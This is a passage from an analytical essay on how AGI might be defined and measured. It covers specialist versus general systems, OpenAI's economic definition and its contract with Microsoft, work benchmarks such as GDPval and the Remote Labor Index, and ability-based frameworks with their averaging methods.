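Some of the largest models already divide their work internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring expert or experts. A developer can therefore add many more parameters without using all of them on every token. Goldfeder and colleagues say that such models achieve their breadth through specialised parts, and that this confirms their point about the limits of generality.

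The "experts" in this design are less like a team of professionals than the name suggests. The router chooses again for each token in each of these layers, so a single sentence about contract law may pass through dozens of experts. Training determines what each expert does, and nothing requires the result to match a human subject such as law or chemistry. The experts also share the rest of the network and are trained together on the same data, so it would usually make no sense to remove one and sell it as a legal product.

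The paper predicts that a general system won't match a specialist at protein folding unless it "internally recovers specialization". This is close to untestable, because if a general system did match the specialist, one could nearly always find some internal division of labour and credit the result to specialisation. If internal specialisation counts, the claim also no longer gives developers a reason to build separate systems.

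The same difficulty affects the paper's advice to connect specialists into larger systems. Goldblum and colleagues show that a program can try many learning methods on a problem, test each on held-back data, and keep the best, with little loss from having more methods to choose from. They count this whole program as a single general learner. To a user who types a request and gets an answer, a well-connected set of specialists is also a general system. The difference still matters to engineers, because separate specialists are easier to test and replace, but may miss improvements they could have gained by learning from each other's tasks.

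### AlphaFold as evidence

AlphaFold is the paper's main evidence that specialisation improves performance. Google DeepMind designed AlphaFold's network and training for one task, predicting a protein's shape, and it was much more accurate than earlier methods. But those methods were also built for protein structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't compare AlphaFold's score with that of a general model on the same proteins.

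AlphaFold would probably do much better than a chatbot at predicting protein structures, but that comparison wouldn't separate the effect of focus from the effect of data. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures measured in laboratories, while a language model learns mostly from text. Testing whether focus itself helps would require giving a general model the same protein data, and enough computing power to learn from it, alongside everything else it learns. AlphaFold does show that a developer can get extraordinary results without first building a general intelligence, which is enough to support the paper's more modest claim that AI doesn't have to be general to be useful.

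### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a more direct comparison because both specialised and general systems have attempted it. It is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each.

| Year | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Four of six problems |
| 2025 | Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 points each |
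| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 of 42 points each |

The 2024 systems were specialised. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer could check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. They took two to three days to reach silver-medal level, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). A year later, the two language models solved five problems and reached gold-medal level. In July 2026, Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, announced the first perfect score by an AI model (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants achieved one.

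Specialised systems therefore held the lead for about a year. But the comparison was uneven, because the language models came later, the problems were different each year, and the companies could use as much data and computing power as they liked. The language models had presumably been trained on far more text of every kind, while the 2024 systems had more concentrated training in formal proof. The language models may also have been trained heavily on competition mathematics, so their success doesn't show that breadth alone was enough.

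The 2026 results no longer separate the two approaches. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to one from Axiom Math, a start-up that concentrates on mathematics. He reported 42 points for all four. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude, not the organisers, graded the answers, so these scores are weaker evidence than the official ones. Even if the grading was right, the test can't show which approach is better, because the specialist and the generalists all got full marks.

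### Specialists made from general models

For most language work, the practical choice is between a general model and a specialised version of one. Comparing these is fairer because both start with the same knowledge, although the specialist then gets extra training. Extra coding training clearly helped Kimi K2.7 Code, but GPT-5-Codex scored only slightly higher at programming than the general GPT-5.

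A hospital or bank faces a similar choice. If it trains a general model further on its own records, it can teach the model things the original developer couldn't have known. That advantage could last for years, because competitors can't get the records. But if the specialised model is better only because it reasons more carefully about medicine or finance, the next general model may well catch up. Whether specialising is worthwhile therefore depends on what the extra training adds and how quickly general models improve.

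### The bitter lesson

In 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton described a pattern in AI research that he called the bitter lesson. Methods that keep improving as computing power grows tend to beat methods that depend on human knowledge of the subject. Chess is a standard example. Programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs built on strong players' advice. The lesson is bitter for researchers who have spent years building their own expertise into a system.

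Many people take Sutton's lesson as an argument for general models. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with the lesson but say it is compatible with specialisation, because using knowledge of a subject to build a system is different from concentrating the system on that subject. As computing power grows, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

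The distinction is sound. A program that learns chess only by playing against itself uses no advice from grandmasters, but it can do nothing except play chess. AlphaFold supports the argument less well, because its designers built a good deal of knowledge about proteins into it. If Sutton is right, a system with less of that knowledge and more computing power should eventually outperform it.

That successor could be a specialist or a generalist. A chess program can produce as many practice games as its developer can pay for, so it can use more computing power while learning only chess. Protein structures are scarcer because laboratories have to measure them. Once a specialist has learned what it can from the available structures, more computing power may help little unless the system also learns from other data, such as protein sequences, chemistry or scientific papers. Each addition makes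 it less of a specialist.

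## AGI defined by economically valuable work

Under some definitions, a company that built only specialised systems could still claim to have built AGI. OpenAI's best-known definition, like Mark Gubrud's from 1997, is about the work a machine can do. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, defines it without reference to economic value, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition is easier to check, but checking it requires several decisions that OpenAI left open.

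### What each phrase leaves open

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much a person may still do. If an accountant has to explain every job to a system and check every figure afterwards, the system may be fast without being autonomous. The plural "systems" also leaves it unclear whether one system must do all the work. If not, a hundred specialised systems could meet the definition together without any of them being general.

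"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker or the best professional in the field, and it could refer to quality, speed or cost. For physical work, the answer depends heavily on whether cost is included. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of all working hours. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The paper also calculates that about 80% of job tasks, by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. A generous reader could use that figure to argue that machines can already do most work, although exposure is a much lower standard than outperforming anyone.

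"Most" presumably means more than half, but the result depends on what we count. Imagine an economy of 100 people who all work the same number of hours and do 50 kinds of task between them.

| Work | Kinds of task | Workers | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Finance and law | 6 | 15 | $100 | $1,500 |
| Care | 15 | 30 | $20 | $600 |
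| Building and repair | 15 | 20 | $30 | $600 |
| Cooking and cleaning | 10 | 15 | $20 | $300 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | | $5,000 |

Suppose a system outperforms people only at software, finance and law, and this work accounts for 70% of wages, 35% of hours and 20% of the kinds of task. The system is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours or kinds of task. Counting whole jobs could give an even lower figure. If all the programmers, bankers and lawyers spend a tenth of their time on something the system can't do, such as winning a client's trust, it still covers 63% of wages but can't take over any job.

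"Economically valuable work" seems to exclude unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, although economists could reasonably put a price on it. (The proposal to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence similarly doesn't define which tasks are useful.) We also have to decide whether the list of valuable work is fixed or changes with prices. Suppose the system lets people buy software, finance and legal work that used to cost $100 for $5. If they buy the same amount as before, this work is now worth $175 out of a total of $1,675. The system still covers 70% of valuable work at the old wages but about 10% at current prices, although it hasn't got any worse. The share at current prices would stay at 70% only if customers bought twenty times as much of this work.

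If the list of valuable tasks is updated as prices change, a system may have to do nearly everything before it covers most of what is still valuable. A fixed list avoids this problem but goes out of date. Some evidence suggests that the list is already changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew and that clients were combining tasks in new ways.

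Employment figures can't show whether AI meets this definition either. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still employ the secretary, because her own time is worth more in the operating theatre. Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) contrasts growing AI capability with this growing human comparative advantage. People could therefore keep many jobs even after machines outperformed them at most work.

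### Tests that use whole jobs

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a more exact test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* His "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In his lecture slides, Nilsson gave the examples of convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

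If every occupation counts once, a roofer's helper matters as much as a programmer, so a developer can't pass by concentrating on well-paid office work. The standard is also lower than OpenAI's, because the machine only has to do each job acceptably. But a thousand special-purpose machines could pass the test together. Nilsson knew jobs could be automated this way and argued instead for building general-purpose systems that could be taught any of them, but his test doesn't measure whether researchers have done so.

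Andrew Ng thinks today's models improve mostly through piecemeal work. At the start of 2026, he proposed a different test, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, and a judge designs several days of work for it. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback while it takes calls. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

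Nobody tells the candidate in advance what the job will be. Ng considers this essential because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions, and because a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He has seen companies' claims about AGI mislead school students choosing a subject and chief executives planning projects. He hopes the test will deflate those claims, and he would be pleased if every system failed it.

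Passing one such test would be weak evidence of generality. A system that could do 70% of remote jobs would pass on a single randomly chosen job 70% of the time, but it would pass on ten in a row less than 3% of the time. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system would have to do. His test is also limited to work done through a computer, so a system could pass without being able to do physical jobs such as roofing.

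### GDPval

Testing machines on whole jobs is slow and expensive, so researchers have built benchmarks from separate pieces of work. The one closest to the Charter definition is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. A language model labelled every task in the O*NET catalogue as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks.

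The result was 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Total American wages are somewhat over $10 trillion, so even a system that could do all the work in those occupations would cover less than a third of that total.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation as a spreadsheet. Each task came with a human expert's finished work, which served as the baseline. To grade a model, another expert in the same occupation compared its work with the baseline without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The grading was not fully blind, since the Grok model sometimes referred to itself by name.

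The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was as good as the expert's or better. A score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of the work. Two people who were equally good at a job would each score about 50% against the other, or somewhat more if some comparisons were ties. The human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 came top in the first results, with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

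More recent results come from a version by Artificial Analysis, which compares models only with one another, so it can't show how close a model is to human experts. In its early form, the judge was a language model. It rates models on the Elo scale from chess, where a bigger gap means the higher-rated player wins more often. Claude Opus 5 reached 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, the model with which Greg Brockman welcomed the AGI era, scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo formula, this means Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. But Astra led three other tests of work at a computer. It took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each document.

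### What supervision costs

The GDPval data also show how much depends on autonomy. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. If the expert lets a model try once, checks the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the checking time, *H* the expert's own working time and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time is therefore about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes.

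GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checked its work, but it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast if somebody did. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, made the expert slower. The calculation slightly understates the time saved, because it assumes the expert starts from scratch after every failure. But skipping the check would be risky. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. About 3% of the work was catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The win rate doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, because a dangerous mistake and a slightly dull report each count as one loss.

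GDPval tasks also require less initiative than most jobs, because the instructions contain everything the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length by leaving out, for example, where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, something many people routinely have to do at work.

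### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mostly from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, began *Remote Labor Index* by paying freelancers on Upwork for past projects. These included the client's brief, any files the client had supplied and the finished product. One freelancer had made a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another had arranged "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

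The final set has 240 projects, which took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose results take a long time to appear. They also left out anything that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which produces the parts of software that users don't see. The index therefore leans towards design, video, audio and other work that people can look at or listen to, although its name suggests that it covers all remote work.

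Three people compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

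The choice between counting tasks and counting money matters here too. The average project cost $633 but the median cost only $200, so a system that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50% but would earn less than 17% of the total value of $143,991. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues define a measure of dollars earned, but nearly everyone quotes the automation rate.

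The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was comparing its own model with a competitor's, so these newest figures deserve some caution until they are independently confirmed. Even so, the best reported score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

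Some of the improvement came from the harness. In the first tests, the models had an hour per project and little of the software that professionals use. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The harness can't explain all of the improvement, since Opus 4.8 had most of the same advantages and completed only about half as many projects as Fable 5.

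### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone could have cited GDPval to argue that AI had overtaken professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it could hardly do any paid work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them for the benchmark | Mostly real freelance projects |
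| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical product | Text, spreadsheets and slides | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| What graders decide | Whose work is better | Whether a client would accept it |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as the tasks in GDPval, but length probably isn't the main reason models do worse on them. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for them. The Center for AI Safety notes that a skilled person can transcribe music quickly and current models can't, while models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Models also do poorly on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take people only two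 hours on average. Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30%. Its developers deliberately made the tasks hard for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files.

The type of work required seems to matter more. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, which language models do best. Projects in the Remote Labor Index often require a model to operate design software and judge the result visually. This was even harder because the models used Linux computers, which don't run Photoshop, so they had to use weaker substitutes.

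The projects can also fail in more ways. In Scale Labs' analysis of early failures, 45.6% were of amateurish quality, 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, and 17.6% had broken files or the wrong file types. Some had several of these problems. A client who ordered five animations usually won't accept four, whereas a GDPval grader can still prefer a report with a small omission.

Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take over, because both benchmarks present self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and nobody asks follow-up questions or changes their mind. Brand and Burnham expect that if a model did very well on both, people would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking them. In the Charter's terms, such a model would outperform humans at many tasks but would not yet be highly autonomous.

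### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to define AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs something more concrete than the Charter definition.

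A contract can leave AGI undefined and instead name who decides when it has arrived. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025), OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let only OpenAI's board make that decision. Microsoft could then keep using the existing models but might lose access to later ones, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own.

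In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the previous year that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits totalled about $100 billion.

A profit threshold is much easier to check than the Charter definition, but profit depends on prices, competition and the cost of running the models as well as on what they can do. A narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do every human job might earn nothing if rivals gave away equally good ones. The threshold makes sense as a way of ensuring that investors get paid before their rights lapse, but it is a poor definition of general intelligence.

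In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also made less depend on the panel's decision than before. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, and it could pursue AGI by itself. But its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue only until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide which work counts and how much of it is "most".

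The panel never got to settle those questions for the contract. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it hadn't changed. On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Also in April, OpenAI published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

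Both companies also wanted more freedom to work with others, so the vague definition of AGI may not be why they dropped the clause. But the new terms use dates and a cap on payments, which lawyers can apply without judging whether a machine is generally intelligent.

### How narrow training can approach the definition

If AGI means being able to do the work that accounts for most wages, a developer approaches it fastest by training a system for the best-paid work. In the imaginary economy above, each kind of software task accounts for $500 of hourly wages and each kind of care task for $40. Teaching the system one more software task therefore counts more than twelve times as much as teaching it one more care task, even if both are equally difficult and add equally to its breadth. If the training carries over to other work, the system also becomes broader as a side effect, but that breadth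 counts toward AGI only if the other work is also valuable.

In a real economy, the developer would have to go well beyond programming. Even if the 4% of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs earned twice the average, they would receive only about 8% of all wages. To reach half, a model would have to cover many other occupations, probably including a good deal of management, medicine and sales. The Charter definition therefore requires a broad range of abilities, but developers can choose which ones. A model could get worse at poetry, explaining things to children or anything else that few people pay for, and still move closer to AGI in OpenAI's sense.

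Benchmarks of paid work create a similar incentive. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents before handing them in, including by turning each page into an image and looking for cut-off text. This raised its win rate against human experts by about 5 percentage points. Tidier documents are useful to customers, but they hardly make a model more general. A developer that trained for this sort of polish in all 44 occupations could raise its score a good deal without enabling the model to do any new kind of work.

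### The case for an economic definition

The best defence of an economic definition is that work is where most people will notice AI. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI has changed from "can it think" to whether it can "hold down a job". Philosophers have no agreed way to tell whether a machine thinks, but an employer can usually tell whether the accounts are right. The work AI can do also largely determines its effect on wages, taxes and unemployment. A machine that can translate but can't cook can still put a translator out of work. On this view, measuring AI's abilities by wages is reasonable because it gives most weight to those that would change the economy most.

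This is a good argument for measuring how much work AI can do, but it is less clear that the result should be called general intelligence. Farm machines can do most of what people did for a living in 1800, with only a few people to drive them. They changed society enormously, but nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. Ability also doesn't guarantee economic effect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, and Anthropic's robot figures show that cost alone can keep a capable machine from being used.

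The public may also expect more from AGI than the Charter requires. Ng thinks people take the term to mean computers as intelligent as humans, able to do most or all knowledge work. If a company announced AGI because its system could do work that accounts for just over half of wages, a student could easily conclude that no subject was worth studying, even those the system was bad at.

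## AGI defined by the human range of abilities

Definitions of AGI based on paid work leave out abilities that nobody pays for. Other definitions compare AI with the full range of human mental abilities, so remembering a friend's story and drafting a contract both count. LeCun's denial that people are general matters little here, because these definitions use the human range only as a standard for comparison. Anyone using such a definition still has to specify which humans to compare AI with, and how to judge a system that is very good at some things and very bad at others.

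### Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into a grid called Levels of AGI. It rates performance (skill) separately from generality (breadth), which it defines as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
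| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is rated at a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may be much better or worse at the rest. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

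Morris and colleagues think level 2, Competent AGI, best matches many existing definitions of AGI. They put OpenAI's Charter definition at level 4, and the view that language models were already AGI in 2023 at level 1. So two people may agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, because they apply the term at different levels.

A Competent AGI, as Morris and colleagues define it, would have a range of abilities that no single person has. Above level 1, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. This is fair for a single task, but a typical lawyer can't write software, read Korean or compose for a string quartet. Compared with skilled programmers, Korean readers and composers, she would fall far below the 50th percentile on most of a long list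 of tasks, and so would everybody else.

The grid also isn't yet an operational definition, because it doesn't state how to decide whether a system qualifies. Morris and colleagues say that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard set of tasks, which they leave to future benchmarks. Until someone chooses those tasks, "most cognitive tasks" is as open to interpretation as "most economically valuable work".

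### Degrees of breadth

The grid has five levels of skill but only two of breadth, so a program that plays nothing but go and a car that can drive itself around a city both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that we need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. Above a zero level for systems that can't do anything, they propose five levels:

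1. The system masters one task, as AlphaGo did.
2. It masters a group of closely related tasks. Their example is Waymo's self-driving car.
3. It works successfully in several fields that require different mental abilities. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
4. It works successfully in the majority of human cognitive fields.
5. It can do every human cognitive task.

This scale separates AlphaGo from the car, but its third level is very wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions, gets the same rating as ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat. A system could go from three fields to just under half of all fields without moving up a level. The scale also has no percentiles, so "successfully" could mean almost any level of skill.

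Morris and colleagues' definition of generality allows for degrees, though their grid doesn't show them. For example, one could report that a system reaches the 50th percentile on 60% of tasks, the 90th on 25% and the 99th on 5%. That would describe breadth and skill together better than either set of labels, but it would still require an agreed list of tasks.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

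*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies such a list. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The standard is a single adult, and the paper explicitly rejects comparing a machine with the combined knowledge of all educated people. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models.

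Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Krakauer is surprised that the AGI debate has largely ignored this research.

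Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10 points each. The current version of their paper has these scores:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
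| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
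| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and they let assessors use the best tests available at the time. Assessors should also reword questions to catch models that have trained on near copies. Different assessors may reach different totals, and readers have to decide whether the grading is reasonable.

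Each ability breaks down into smaller ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for finding hidden patterns, and none for adapting to an unstated rule. Memory retrieval includes four points for avoiding invented facts, and neither model got any of them. One example question is what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer is that he never had one.

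Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what they learn from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia". Developers work around it by loading everything the model needs, such as all the code for a program, into its context window, the text it can take in at once. This takes a lot of computing power and becomes impractical for work that builds on weeks of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models look more general than they are. They count web search as another, because it makes up for unreliable recall.

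Workarounds may deserve to count. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework also covers memory, care only about how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. If a harness saved notes after each conversation and gave the model the right ones later, the system could recall an earlier shopping list, which is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' example tasks. Written notes might help much less with a skill that takes practice, such as telling musical notes apart, but that is a reason to test skills as well as recall.

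The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so we can't use them to judge how GPT-6 Astra would do. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, mainly because of problems with memory, invented facts and vision.

Many well-educated adults wouldn't score 100% either. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics include calculus, which plenty of graduates have forgotten or never learned. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. A deaf professor would lose all ten points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory, so she couldn't score above 88%, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The list describes a very capable and complete human mind, and falling short of it doesn't show that a mind isn't general.

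### Why the method of averaging matters

Adding up the ten scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with 90% in nine abilities and zero in the tenth gets 81%, the same as a system with 81% in all ten. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that this is misleading because mental abilities depend on one another. For example, someone who can't keep the steps of an argument in mind can't reason well.

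He proposes using the generalised mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. As *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the system with nine scores of 90% gets an overall score of zero. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

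Choosing any one value of *p* would be somewhat arbitrary, so Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. The table compares his figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with those for the imaginary system.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine scores of 90%, one of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 | 81 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 73 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 | 0 |
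| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 | 32 |

Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, which explains the one-point difference from the current figure. The geometric mean is 16, even though GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing, and taking the tenth root makes that number much larger. The tenth root of one millionth, for example, is about 0.25. With a true zero, GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, and its overall score falls only slightly, to about 22.

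The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because all these averages are 100% when a system gets full marks in every ability and lower otherwise. It does affect how close a system seems to be. GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by one average and about a quarter of the way by another.

The two methods also give developers different incentives. If GPT-5's visual score rose from 40% to 70%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points and Fourati's measure by only about one. If its memory storage score rose from zero to 30%, the arithmetic mean would also rise by three points, but Fourati's measure would rise from 24 to about 55. A company could raise its arithmetic mean by working on whatever was cheapest to train, but to do well on Fourati's measure it would have to work on the model's worst ability, even if no customer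 had asked for it.

This seems too sensitive. A poor memory is much better than none, but it is hard to believe that having one would more than double a system's general intelligence. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored normally on intelligence tests, though he couldn't live independently. His case supports Fourati's view that one missing ability can be disabling, but not the idea that it eliminates general intelligence.

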